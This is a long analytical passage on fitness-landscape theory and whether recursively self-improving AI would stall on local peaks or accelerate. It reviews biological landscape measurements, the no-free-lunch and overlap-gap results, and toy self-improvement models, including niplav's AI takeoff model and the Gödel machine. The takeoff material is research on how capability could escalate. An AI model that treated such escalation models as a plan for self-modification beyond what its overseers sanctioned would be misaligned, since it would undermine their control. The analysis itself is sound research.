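The best-known measured example of a rugged landscape that is easy to navigate comes from a gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine positions in the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Each position can hold any of four DNA letters, so there are 262,144 possible variants. They tested more than 260,000 of these by measuring how well bacteria carrying each one grew with the drug present.

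The researchers classed 74 of the landscape's 514 peaks as high. If walkers ended on peaks at random, about 14% would reach a high one, but in simulations 76.5% did. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* describes the high peaks as more like Mount Fuji than the Matterhorn, with wide slopes where many variants begin. A different dose or temperature would have produced a different landscape.

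Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked how general this is. They point out that the 514 peaks belong to only part of the landscape, the 135,178 variants that work or are one change away from one that does. The full landscape has 4,055 peaks, and the result holds fairly well there, with 69.1% of walks still reaching the highest 14% of peaks.

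This result doesn't generalise as well to other genes and molecules. Across six measured landscapes, including this one, the share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In NK landscapes of the same size as the bacterial one, the share fell from 100% at *K* = 0 to 24.8% at the maximum *K*. Higher peaks could be reached from more starting points in every landscape that Li and Zhang examined, but they were still not always easy to reach.

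These percentages describe how a peak ranks among other peaks, while S3 is about its height relative to the best design. In large systems, a peak can rank high and still be far below the best design. On a House of Cards landscape with 1,000 parts and averaged contributions, for example, a peak can rank in the top 14% and be only about a tenth of the way up from an average design to the best one. The measured landscapes are much smaller (the bacterial one has nine positions), so we can't tell from them whether larger systems get stuck far below their best designs.

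Having many peaks can also be harmless, if they are all about equally high. In *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, Srivastava and Payne (2022) studied cases where the best value of a trait is low or intermediate. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to a trait when switched on, and the ideal total is 5. There are 252 ways to switch on exactly five parts, and no two of them are one step apart, so the landscape has 252 peaks, all at the maximum height. In Srivastava and Payne's models, selection for low or intermediate values usually made the landscape more rugged, but the local peaks tended to be nearly as high as the global one.

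A landscape can become easier to climb as it becomes more rugged. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, Schulz, Tan and colleagues measured the stability of all 1,024 combinations of ten mutations in an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19. One position influenced the effects of nearly all the others. Mutating it made the landscape more rugged overall but could make the best combination easier to reach, because the added ruggedness steered walkers towards it. In such a landscape, a few influential parts largely determine where walkers go, so the number of interactions is a poor predictor of whether a walker will get stuck.

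The Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 differs from the original strain by 15 mutations in the region that binds to human cells. According to Krug and Oros, none of the roughly 1.3 trillion orders in which those mutations could occur raises binding strength at every step. Yet Li and Zhang found that simulated walks on the same landscape had a relatively high chance of reaching high peaks. A search can therefore have a good chance of reaching a high peak even when no direct route between two particular designs goes uphill all the way.

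### Neutral changes in software and neural networks

Neutral networks would matter for self-improving AI if many changes to AI systems leave their performance unchanged. This is true of ordinary software. Eric Schulte and colleagues tested 22 programs in the early 2010s by making random changes such as deleting, copying or swapping pieces of code. More than 30% of the changed programs still passed all their tests. At that rate, a program with 10,000 possible single edits would have some 3,000 equal neighbours, far above Maynard Smith's threshold of one.

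A large neutral network is useful only if moving through it brings new improvements within reach. Adding ten unused on/off settings to a program multiplies the number of equal designs by 1,024, but none of these versions is closer to a better program than the others. Schulte and colleagues found some evidence of useful neutrality, since some of their changed programs no longer had bugs that the original tests had missed. But programs that pass the same tests aren't necessarily equally good, and a neutral edit could also introduce a bug that the tests don't catch.

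AI benchmarks also create ties. A test with 500 questions has only 501 possible scores, so many different systems must share a score, much as designs do in the NKq model. Scores also vary by chance, typically by nearly two percentage points for a system that answers 80% of the questions correctly, so a developer can't distinguish that system from one that is slightly better or worse. Newman and Engelhardt note that selection in evolution likewise can't detect very small differences in fitness.

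A self-improving system that accepts tied scores could drift to designs from which new improvements are within reach. It could also drift downhill undetected by accepting many changes that are each slightly harmful. Periodically repeating the test on fresh questions would catch this. Drifting also needs variety, and a language model that keeps proposing similar edits would explore only a small part of the network.

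Neural networks with different weights can tie exactly in fitness. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. With a common type of unit that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, a developer can also double a unit's incoming weights and constant term and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. So every network of this type belongs to a vast set of equal designs. These ties are mostly useless for search because all the networks in the set compute the same thing.

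Connections between separately trained networks are less obvious but may matter more. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks from different random starting weights. They found curved paths between the finished networks along which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stayed nearly constant. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues showed that a straight path also works for some networks, once the units of one network are reordered to match the other's.

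In these experiments, trained networks appear to lie in connected regions of low loss rather than in separate valleys, which would be Wright's peaks turned upside down. This is evidence against S3 for the weights of a neural network, since a solution that looks isolated along one line may be easy to leave along another. But the paths connect networks that perform about equally well, so they don't establish that a better one lies along the way. The experiments also hold the network's architecture and task fixed, while a system that redesigns itself may change both.

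## What foresight and larger steps add to a search

According to premise S2 of the stalling argument, a system changes itself by small steps and keeps a step only if it helps. But engineers can change several parts together, and they can often predict what a change will do. Either ability could take a searcher off a peak, because whether a design is a peak depends on which steps the searcher can take. How far the searcher then gets depends on the landscape.

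### Testing more designs

When every part affects every other, a searcher can find better designs only by testing more of them. The best of *m* designs has a fitness of about √(2 ln *m* / *N*), as derived earlier. The table applies this formula to a system with 100 parts and a searcher that stops only when its design beats every other design within a given number of changes.

| Changes allowed at once | Designs compared | Approximate fitness of the best |
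|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 0.55 |
| Any number | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.18 |

Going from one change to four takes about 40,000 times as many tests, and the searcher still ends below half the maximum. Another tenfold increase in tests would add only about 0.04. If an AI system is better only because it tests designs faster, premise A1 (better systems search better) is true on this landscape but makes little difference.

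A searcher could also jump to a distant design instead of checking the nearby ones. Kauffman and Levin found that the wait for a successful long jump roughly doubles after each success. *Fitness landscapes and evolution* gives the reason: each successful jump leaves, on average, only half as many fitter designs. After ten successful jumps, the next one takes about a thousand times as many tries as the first. Some jumps also land much higher than average, which lengthens the later waits further. A searcher can expect only about 13 improvements from a million random designs, and about 20 from a billion.

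Most landscapes have some correlation between neighbours, but if designs more than a certain distance apart have unrelated fitness, this correlation only delays the doubling that slows the search. A long walk eventually behaves like a walk on an uncorrelated landscape, with each stretch of that distance counting as one step.

### Steps that suit the problem

A larger step isn't always an advantage. *Human search in a fitness landscape* gives the example of a searcher that must change exactly two parts at a time. If it starts with an even number of parts in state 1, it can never reach a design with an odd number, which rules out half of all designs.

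The same paper describes a puzzle built from nested modules. The eight-part version has 16 peaks for a searcher that changes one part at a time. People trying to solve the puzzle often moved or changed whole modules. When the researchers gave these moves to a simple hill-climbing program, the program's landscape became much smoother, although no fitness value had changed. In several other experiments, people changed an average of about 2.5 parts at a time, so S2 is a poor description of human search even on small problems.

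Evolution has larger steps too, such as inversions, in which a stretch of DNA turns around and swaps strands. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (Trujillo, Banse and Beslon, 2022) models inversions on NK landscapes with 100 parts in a ring. Each inversion reverses the order of a segment and then switches every part in it to the other state, so 0010 becomes 1011. An inversion of a single part is an ordinary one-part change, so inversions add new steps without removing any.

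They ran 100 adaptive walks of each kind for every value of *K*, with contributions between 0 and 1. The middle two rows of the table give the highest average each kind of walk reached at any *K*.

| Interactions | Final fitness with single changes | Final fitness with inversions |
|---|---|---|
| None (*K* = 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| With adjacent parts, best *K* | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| With random parts, best *K* | 0.722 | 0.732 |
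| Every part with every other (*K* = 99) | 0.579 | 0.610 |

The gain at *K* = 99 comes simply from testing more designs. A ring of 100 parts allows 10,000 inversions, but about half have the same effect as a shorter inversion, which leaves roughly 5,000 different neighbours. The best of 5,000 random designs has an average fitness of about 0.606, close to the 0.610 in the simulations. A searcher that tried every pair of changes would have about as many neighbours and should do about as well.

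The gain with adjacent interactions has a different cause. An inversion changes neighboring parts, which are the ones that interact on this landscape, so it can rearrange one interacting group and leave the others alone. Segments of up to 16 parts were enough for most of the gain. With random partners, the same inversion disturbs groups all over the system, and Trujillo and colleagues found almost no benefit for *K* up to about 40.

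Their measurements showed that inversions make the landscape rougher, not smoother as they had considered. The typical difference in fitness between neighbours was about as large for inversions at *K* = 1 as for single changes at *K* = 50. Most inversions are bad, but the walkers benefit because there are so many to choose from. Large changes to software are similar. Most proposals may fail badly, but the search can still go well if testing takes few resources and the developer can undo the failures.

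*Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found that progress with inversions comes in bursts. After a long wait, one successful inversion makes a series of further changes possible. A self-improving system that makes no progress for a long time may therefore need one large change before small steps work again.

### Searching with a map

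So far, the searcher has had to build a design to learn its fitness. A searcher with a model of the landscape can reject most designs without building them.

In 2000, Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal, who study business strategy, gave simulated firms a map of an NK landscape. The map covered only some parts of a design and showed, for each setting of those parts, the average fitness of all the designs that shared it. A firm chose the best setting on the map and then improved the design by trial and error. Even a crude map helped, because it led firms to start their climb in a better region.

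How much such a map can help depends on how the parts interact. Suppose a system has 20 parts and the map covers ten of them. If the parts don't interact, the best point on the map puts all ten in their better state, which on average gives half of the possible gain over an average design. If every part affects every other, each point on the map is an average over 1,024 unrelated designs. Averaging nearly cancels the differences between these designs, so the best point gives only about 2% of the possible gain.

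In a 2004 study of US patents, Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson found that science made the most difference when an invention combined tightly coupled parts, and little difference when the parts were fairly independent. They treated references to scientific papers as a sign that inventors had used science, and they measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Their finding differs from the previous result, which seems to suggest that maps help least where trial and error also works badly.

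The two results are compatible because a scientific theory is a better kind of map. It can predict how particular parts will behave together, whereas Gavetti and Levinthal's map averages over the parts it leaves out. Inventors can manage without a theory when the parts are independent. The patent evidence is correlational, and inventors who read scientific papers may differ from others in other ways. *Human search in a fitness landscape* also notes that patent studies disagree about how much inventors rely on small local steps.

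A recent experiment let a language model write the map. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas (2026), in *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, used a simple searcher that changes a chosen number of randomly picked parts at each step and keeps the result if it is at least as good. The language model's task was to help the searcher choose that number. The experiment had three stages:

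1. The researchers ran the searcher 300 times on one landscape with 50 parts and *K* = 2, using simple rules for the number of changes. They recorded how often each number led to an improvement at each level of fitness.
2. They gave this table to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, which wrote a short program to predict the result of a step.
3. At each step of a new search, the searcher asked the program which number of changes had the best predicted result.

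In the test, the program ran 100 searches on each of 15 landscapes, with 10,000 steps per search. Fitness here is the sum of the 50 contributions.

| How the searcher chose the number of changes | Average best fitness |
|---|---|
| With the program's predictions | 36.94 |
| Always five | 36.32 |
| At random | 36.31 |
| Always one | 35.21 |

The program ranked first on all 15 landscapes, even though its data came from only one of them. It also beat the other rules at *K* = 3 and *K* = 4 without any new data. But a searcher that always changed five parts, with no model, achieved about two-thirds of the program's advantage over single changes. The comparison also doesn't count the 300 runs that produced the data.

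Changing the same number of parts at every step is inefficient, as the table of results shows. When fitness was between 20 and 25, changing 25 parts at once improved the design 87% of the time, compared with 51% for changing one. When fitness was between 34 and 36, changing one part helped in only 0.2% of tries, and changing two helped in 3.3%. Many searches at that level had presumably reached a design that no single change could improve, so they needed a slightly larger step.

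Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas also tested a problem with a valley just below the top, where the last two wrong parts have to change together. Standard adaptive rules reduce the number of changes when progress stops, which is the wrong response here, and they failed in every run. The searcher with the program succeeded in all 100 runs, because changing two parts at a time was enough to find the right pair among 1,225. When the valley was three changes wide, the searcher succeeded in 78% of runs. When it was four changes wide, there were about 230,000 combinations, and the searcher never succeeded within 50,000 steps.

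This foresight is limited. The program predicted how many parts to change, but the parts themselves were still chosen at random. It also depended on the measurements. With only a general description of the NK problem, it did worse than the simple rules. A stronger system might learn which parts interact, which could help much more.

### When no method is better than another

The *no free lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, appears to contradict A1. It applies to search methods that never test a design twice and use no information about a landscape except the fitness of the designs they test. Averaged over all possible landscapes on a given set of designs, all such methods perform equally well, so none does better than random sampling.

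Suppose exactly one of four designs works, and each is equally likely to be the one. A searcher needs 2.5 tests on average to find the working design, whatever order it uses. If one design is more likely to work than the others, a searcher that knows which one can test it first and will need fewer tests on average.

Igel and Toussaint prove in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly when any two landscapes with the same fitness values, assigned to different designs, are equally likely. NK landscapes meet this condition at *K* = *N* − 1, because all the fitness values are independent. With 100 parts, every method then needs about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> tests on average to find the global optimum.

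At lower *K* the condition fails because neighbours tend to have similar fitness. Shuffling the values among the designs would destroy that similarity, so the shuffled landscape is much less likely. Igel and Toussaint show that quite weak assumptions are enough to ensure the theorem doesn't apply, such as that no landscape in the set has the largest possible number of peaks. Some method can then do better than random sampling, but perhaps only slightly, so they describe the result as a possible "Free Appetizer" rather than a guaranteed free lunch.

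Researchers disagree about what the theorem means in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that a method that beats random search on some landscapes must lose by the same total amount on the rest, and that the theorem doesn't become irrelevant merely because some landscapes are more likely than others. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, argues in effect that nobody needs to search most of those other landscapes. The vast majority have no structure, so every method does about equally badly on them. A small minority are deceptive, with structure that leads a good method the wrong way.

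McDermott also rejects the common conclusion that every type of problem needs its own specialised method, since a general method may already suit the problems people care about. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes a similar point about machine learning, citing evidence that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards simple patterns. This would explain why one kind of model can learn so many different things.

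McDermott's view seems right for AI design. A program's performance depends on what it computes, and similar programs often compute similar things, so the landscape is far from a random assignment of scores. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt A1. But it does show that a better searcher's advantage must come from some regularity in the landscape, and the size of that advantage remains an empirical question.

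### Barriers for whole classes of methods

A second group of results concerns particular families of random problems that do have structure. In one example, each pair of members of a club has a 50% chance of knowing each other, and the aim is to find the largest group who all know one another. In a club with a million members, that group has about 40 people. A simple method, which adds one member at a time who knows everybody chosen so far, finds a group of about 20. The computer scientist Richard Karp pointed this out in 1976 and asked for a better method. When Gamarnik reviewed the problem in *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), nobody had found a fast method that did substantially better, and he called this embarrassing.

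Gamarnik's explanation for such failures uses the overlap gap, where two near-best solutions are either very similar or very different. The argument applies to *stable* methods, whose answer changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. It goes as follows:

1. Take two unrelated random problems, A and B, and turn A into B through a long series of tiny changes.
2. Suppose that near-best solutions to any two problems in the series are either very similar or very different, and that solutions to A are always very different from solutions to B.
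3. Run a stable method on every problem in the series. Its answer to A and its answer to B must be very different if both are near-best, but each answer is only slightly different from the one before.
4. At some point, an answer must therefore be moderately different from the answer to A. No near-best solution lies at that distance, so the method has failed on at least one problem.

The conclusion holds for any stable method, however sophisticated. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) applies overlap gaps to several classes of methods, including Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of step-by-step improvement.

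These limits sometimes match what known methods achieve, as in the search for the largest set of points with no links between them in a sparse random network. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) recounts how the first proof left open whether local methods could find sets of up to about 85% of the maximum size. Later proofs lowered the limit to half the maximum size, which local methods reach.

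In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang prove an overlap gap for NK landscapes. Their theorem concerns a single landscape, so it is not enough for Gamarnik's argument, which needs the gap to hold across a whole series of landscapes. The theorem therefore limits what a searcher can do in small steps near the top, but it does not rule out other ways of getting there.

An overlap gap also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found one in the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a random network, which students learn to solve in a first algorithms course. Two near-shortest paths are almost always either identical or nearly separate, so no stable method can find them reliably. The textbook methods, which are not stable, solve the problem. Li and Schramm also cite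 a type of logic puzzle that has an overlap gap but is easy to solve with ordinary algebra.

Koehler and Shin (2025) showed in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* that the gap disappears if the searcher represents the problem differently. The searcher works with a tree that connects the starting point to every other point in the network, rather than a single path, and tries to reduce the total distance from the start to all those points. Small improving steps then succeed, even though the task seems harder because it includes finding the shortest path to every point.

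This search never gets stuck. If some point in the tree is farther from the start than it needs to be, the network must contain a link from a point *u* to a point *v* that would give *v* a shorter route than the tree does. The searcher disconnects *v* from its current branch and attaches it to *u*. This shortens the route to *v* and to everything beyond it, and lengthens no other route. A tree with no such step left contains only shortest paths.

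So a searcher that changes its representation can remove a barrier that more computing power would not. A capable self-improving AI might find a better representation, and neither S2 nor an overlap gap rules that out. But nobody has a general method for finding such representations, and some problems may not have one.

### How much a searcher can learn

An early online essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, accepts that intelligence can think ahead and "jump fitness gaps", but argues that real novelty depends on luck, for an intelligent designer as much as for evolution. This is exactly true on a landscape where every part affects every other, since no method beats random sampling there, but far from true if the landscape has a structure that the searcher can discover.

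If a system has 100 parts in ten separate blocks of ten, a searcher that doesn't know which parts belong together can find out by testing one design and every design within two changes of it, which takes 5,051 tests. The effect of changing two parts together is exactly the sum of their separate effects if the parts don't interact, and almost certainly differs from that sum if they do. With the same number of tests, the blind searcher reached only 0.41 on the landscape without structure.

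The searcher can then try all 1,024 settings of each block in turn, which takes about 10,000 more tests. After some 15,000 tests in total, it has found the best of 10<sup>30</sup> designs. With normally distributed contributions, that design has a fitness of about 1.03, compared with 0.50 for a typical peak on the same landscape. Premise S1, strong interaction, holds within each block, and small blind steps end at a poor peak. The searcher avoids this because it uses its tests to learn about the landscape as well as to look for improvements.

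Knowing which parts interact isn't always enough to find the best design. With random partners, the problem is NP-complete from *K* = 2 upwards, even for a searcher with a complete list of the interactions. A commenter on the essay raises a similar worry about self-improvement, because designing circuits and managing memory both involve NP-hard problems, but adds that the cases that come up in practice may be regular enough to solve efficiently. Moreover, NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and a self-improving system only needs designs that are better than its current one.

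Measurement error makes the structure harder to learn. The test for interactions compares small differences in fitness, so a noisy benchmark could hide weak interactions or suggest false ones. Testing changes on large models is also expensive, so AI developers often try them on small models first. The results are a reliable guide to the larger landscape only if the parts interact in the same way at both sizes.

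## Models in which the searcher improves as it climbs

In the searches described so far, the searcher does not become more capable, but a self-improving system's ability to search depends on the design it has reached. Premise A1 of the acceleration argument is that a better system searches better, and several researchers have modeled this idea formally.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, points out that stronger search results alone don't show that the search mechanism has improved. A searcher may find better designs because it has more computing power or has run for longer. For each of these models, we therefore need to know exactly how ability changes the search.

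### A search radius that grows with height

The blogger niplav, in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulated a searcher that can look further the higher it stands. Each point on a grid represents an algorithm, and its height is that algorithm's power to search. The heights come from a fractal method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring points are similar and there are few abrupt peaks. Each step of the simulation has four parts:

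1. A growth factor rises by 0.1%, to represent outside growth in computing power or money.
2. The searcher's intelligence *I* becomes its height multiplied by this factor.
3. The searcher moves to the best adjacent point if that point is higher.
4. It checks every point within a distance of about *I*<sup>2/*d*</sup> in each direction, where *d* is the number of dimensions, and moves to the highest.

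In two dimensions that distance is *I*, so a searcher with an intelligence of 100 checks a square about 200 points wide, or about 40,000 points, in one step. Doubling its intelligence quadruples the number of points it checks in any number of dimensions.

niplav ran the simulation once on each of 14 grids, which had between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Nine runs showed sudden jumps in intelligence after the first step. In one run, the searcher's height went from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246, and stayed there.

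The five runs without jumps used the five smallest grids, which a searcher can cover almost immediately. According to niplav, one of the nine runs with jumps is probably invalid because the terrain method doesn't support its grid size.

The later jumps depend on outside growth. If a searcher finds nothing higher within its radius, it stays where it is, and only the 0.1% growth per step extends the radius. Suppose a searcher in two dimensions stands at height 100 and the nearest higher point is 150 away. Its radius takes about 406 steps to reach that point. If that point has height 160, the radius then jumps from 150 to 240, which may bring another higher point within reach.

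The jumps also depend on the landscape. On the most rugged NK landscape with 100 parts, with contributions between 0 and 1, checking four million designs instead of one million raises the best fitness found only from about 0.64 to 0.65. If intelligence were proportional to fitness there, doubling it would bring very little further improvement, and the process would soon fade out.

In a later comment, niplav said they no longer endorsed the post much, partly because its terrain has too many middling heights, whereas most real algorithms are useless and a few are excellent. They also thought a branching tree would represent the space of programs better than a grid.

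### Programs that write programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a finite set of programs, with no terrain or distance. Each program is a list of its probabilities of writing each program in the set. At every step the current program writes a candidate, which replaces the current one if it scores higher. A program's ability to search is therefore its chance of writing good successors.

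The score is the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program, so lower is better. This looks circular, because the number of steps depends on which candidates the system accepts, and that depends on their scores. Wang avoids the problem by working outwards from the best program. In this example with four programs, A is the best:

| Current program | Chance of writing A | Chance of writing B | Chance of writing C | Chance of writing D |
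|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

The scores follow in order:

1. A has a score of 0.
2. If the system accepts only A, program B needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average, C needs 1/0.25 = 4, and D never gets there. B has the lowest number, so its score is 4/3.
3. The system now accepts B as well. C writes A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and neither half of the time. Its expected number of steps *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5*E*, which gives 8/3. D needs 1/0.58 steps to write B and then another 4/3, or about 3.057 in total. C is lower, so its score is 8/3.
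4. D never writes C, so its score stays at about 3.057.

A search guided by this score can't get trapped, because any program with a finite score, other than the best one, has some chance of writing a program with a better score. A different score could create traps. Suppose the system ranked programs by their skill at some task, and D came second to A. D can write only B and itself, so once the system reached D, it would reject every B and stay at D forever. It would get stuck because it selects for skill at the task rather than ability to improve.

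Wang tested the model on random sets of up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) programs. The starting program was equally likely to write any program in the set, while each of the others could write only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs. The expected number of steps to the best program grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added the same number of steps. All 100 test runs on one of the largest sets found the best program.

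This is much faster than searching by random long jumps, where the wait roughly doubles after each success. In Wang's model the score keeps the waits short, because a program ranks highly only if it tends to lead quickly to the best one. The random lists also help, because if each program can write about 55 others, about 3,000 programs are within two steps and 166,000 within three. Short routes therefore exist almost everywhere, and the searcher can use the score to choose which to follow.

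The search is fast only because the scores are computed beforehand. Computing them means working through every program's list of possible successors. For about a million programs with 55 successors each, that is some 58 million entries, whereas finding the best program by checking each one would take about a million checks. Wang acknowledges that computing the scores takes longer, and suggests that a practical system could score programs by how well they do on design tasks. The model does not show how well the search would work with such an imperfect score.

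### A one-way tree of designs

In Harris's model, programs design their successors, and a program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. The possible designs form an endless tree, and a line of programs never returns to an earlier design. Programs have no neighbours in the usual sense, so there are no peaks, but a line can enter a branch that contains no better designs.

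Harris compares branches by their *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants multiply each generation. If *Z*(*s*) is the total amount of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup> as *s* grows.

Suppose one program has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Another has a fitness of 0.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first program's line has grown to 3 times its original size and the second's to 256 times. A temporary drop in fitness therefore isn't a barrier in this model, provided people still give the weaker program some computing power.

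The exponent can fall from parent to descendant but never rise, because a program's descendants include all the descendants of its successors. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A line that always goes up approaches a fitness of 2, while a line that goes down first falls to 1/2 and can never rise above 1. Lines that improve early multiply faster and take over the population.

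Without further assumptions, fitness can still shrink to zero. Harris considers two conditions that prevent this when fitness has an upper bound. Under the weaker condition, every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. The population's average fitness may then keep rising and falling, but its geometric mean over many generations can't end up below η times the highest reachable fitness, which is only a tenth of the maximum if η is 0.1.

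The stronger condition requires every program to have at least a chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. To see why average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value, suppose that value is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9:

- At least one program with a fitness above 1.9 is reachable. If its fitness is 1.95, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in each generation.
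- Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the good locked copies, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The good locked copies therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for any level between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness must approach 2, though it may take a long time. A group that multiplies by 1.95 gains only about 2.6% per generation on rivals that multiply by 1.9. If it starts a million times smaller, it needs about 530 generations to catch up.

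The theorem gives little support to A1. Harris also proves that locked copies take over the whole population, so almost every program eventually stops designing anything new. The population reaches high fitness by preserving its best designs rather than by its members becoming better designers.

The mathematics also allows population shares to be arbitrarily small, so every successor with any chance of appearing gets some share, and a fit one can grow from there. A real project can run only a limited number of systems, and would almost certainly never try a successor that appears once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. The "highest reachable" fitness in the theorem could therefore be far above anything the project would find.

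If fitness has no upper bound, a large share of the population can repeatedly have low fitness even with locking, although average fitness at times reaches arbitrarily high values. The tree also leaves out a common way of improving software, since two lines can never merge or borrow parts from each other.

### Choosing the next test

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) ran searchers of different ability on NK landscapes with 100 parts and a *K* of 2, 4 or 6. At each step, a searcher tests one available change. With probability β it picks the one with the largest gain, and otherwise it picks at random. It keeps a change that raises fitness and never tests the same change twice. Some changes become available only after others have succeeded, and most scenarios also include dummy changes that never help.

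The advantage of a higher β follows from a short calculation. If a fraction *r* of the options would raise fitness, a random pick succeeds with probability *r*. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)*r*,

and the average wait for a success is 1 divided by this. A searcher with ability β<sub>1</sub> is faster than one with ability β<sub>0</sub> by a factor of

[β<sub>1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>)*r*] / [β<sub>0</sub> + (1 − β<sub>0</sub>)*r*].

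For β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and β<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, the factor is 1.7 if half the options are useful and 6.2 if one in twenty is. As useful options become rarer, the factor approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ability matters most when nearly all options are useless, because a random searcher then wastes most of its tests.

The table shows how long each searcher took to reach its final fitness, averaged over 100 runs. An ordinary test takes one unit of time unless the table gives another figure.

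| Conditions | Time with β = 0.1 | Time with β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 parts already settled, no dummies | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70 parts already settled, 300 dummies | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| 10 parts already settled, 900 dummies | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, but ten tests take 20 times as long | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 parts already settled, 900 dummies, 100 units per test | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
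| The same, but ten tests take 5 times as long | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The slow tests reduce the better searcher's advantage because good choices don't shorten individual tests. The formula only approximates these results because it assumes that the mix of options stays the same, but each searcher gradually uses up its pool.

The ceiling of nine comes from the chosen values of β. If the weaker searcher had a β of 0.0009, the ceiling would be 1,000. More importantly, β never changes during a run, so the searcher does not improve as it climbs. Unlocking new options, which Luuk argues works like self-improvement on a small scale, only gives the searcher more to choose from and does not make it choose better.

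A small change to the model would make the searcher improve. Suppose that random picks never succeed, β starts at 0.1, and each success raises it by 0.1. Ten successes then take 10 + 5 + 3.3 + … + 1, or about 29 tests on average, compared with 100 if β stays at 0.1. By the tenth success β has reached 1, so every test succeeds and the process can't speed up any further.

All of Luuk's searchers reached about the same final fitness, after roughly 9 to 12 successful changes, and higher ability only got them there sooner. The set-up makes this result likely, since every searcher changes one part at a time and draws on the same pool. A searcher may even stop below a peak, because a change that fails early is never retested, though it might help later. A1 holds in this model, but it does not weaken premise S3 of the stalling argument, that small steps soon end far below the best design.

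The time per test is also fixed. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation doesn't capture.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a self-improving program that he claimed can't get stuck at a local optimum.

The machine runs a problem solver, which acts on the world, alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the reward to maximise and the machine's own code. It looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine switches. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

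This removes premise S2's restriction to small steps. It also allows temporary losses, because the machine maximizes expected reward over its remaining life. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware because it has proved that doing so will increase its expected total reward.

Schmidhuber calls each switch "globally optimal", with "no local maxima!" His short proof compares switching with continuing the search, and the expected reward from continuing already accounts for every better rewrite the search might find later. So if the machine has proved that switching now is better, waiting for another rewrite is not worthwhile.

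"Globally optimal" therefore describes the decision to switch, not the new design. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit a day and has 1,000 days left. With rewrite A, it would earn 2 units a day, or 2,000 in total, but the search would end. With rewrite B, it would earn 10 units a day, but it needs *d* days to find a proof for B. Waiting for B earns *d* + 10(1,000 − *d*) = 10,000 − 9*d*. If *d* is 889 or more, A is the better choice. The machine could then settle permanently on a design that earns a fifth as much per day as B, and the switch would still be globally optimal in the theorem's sense.

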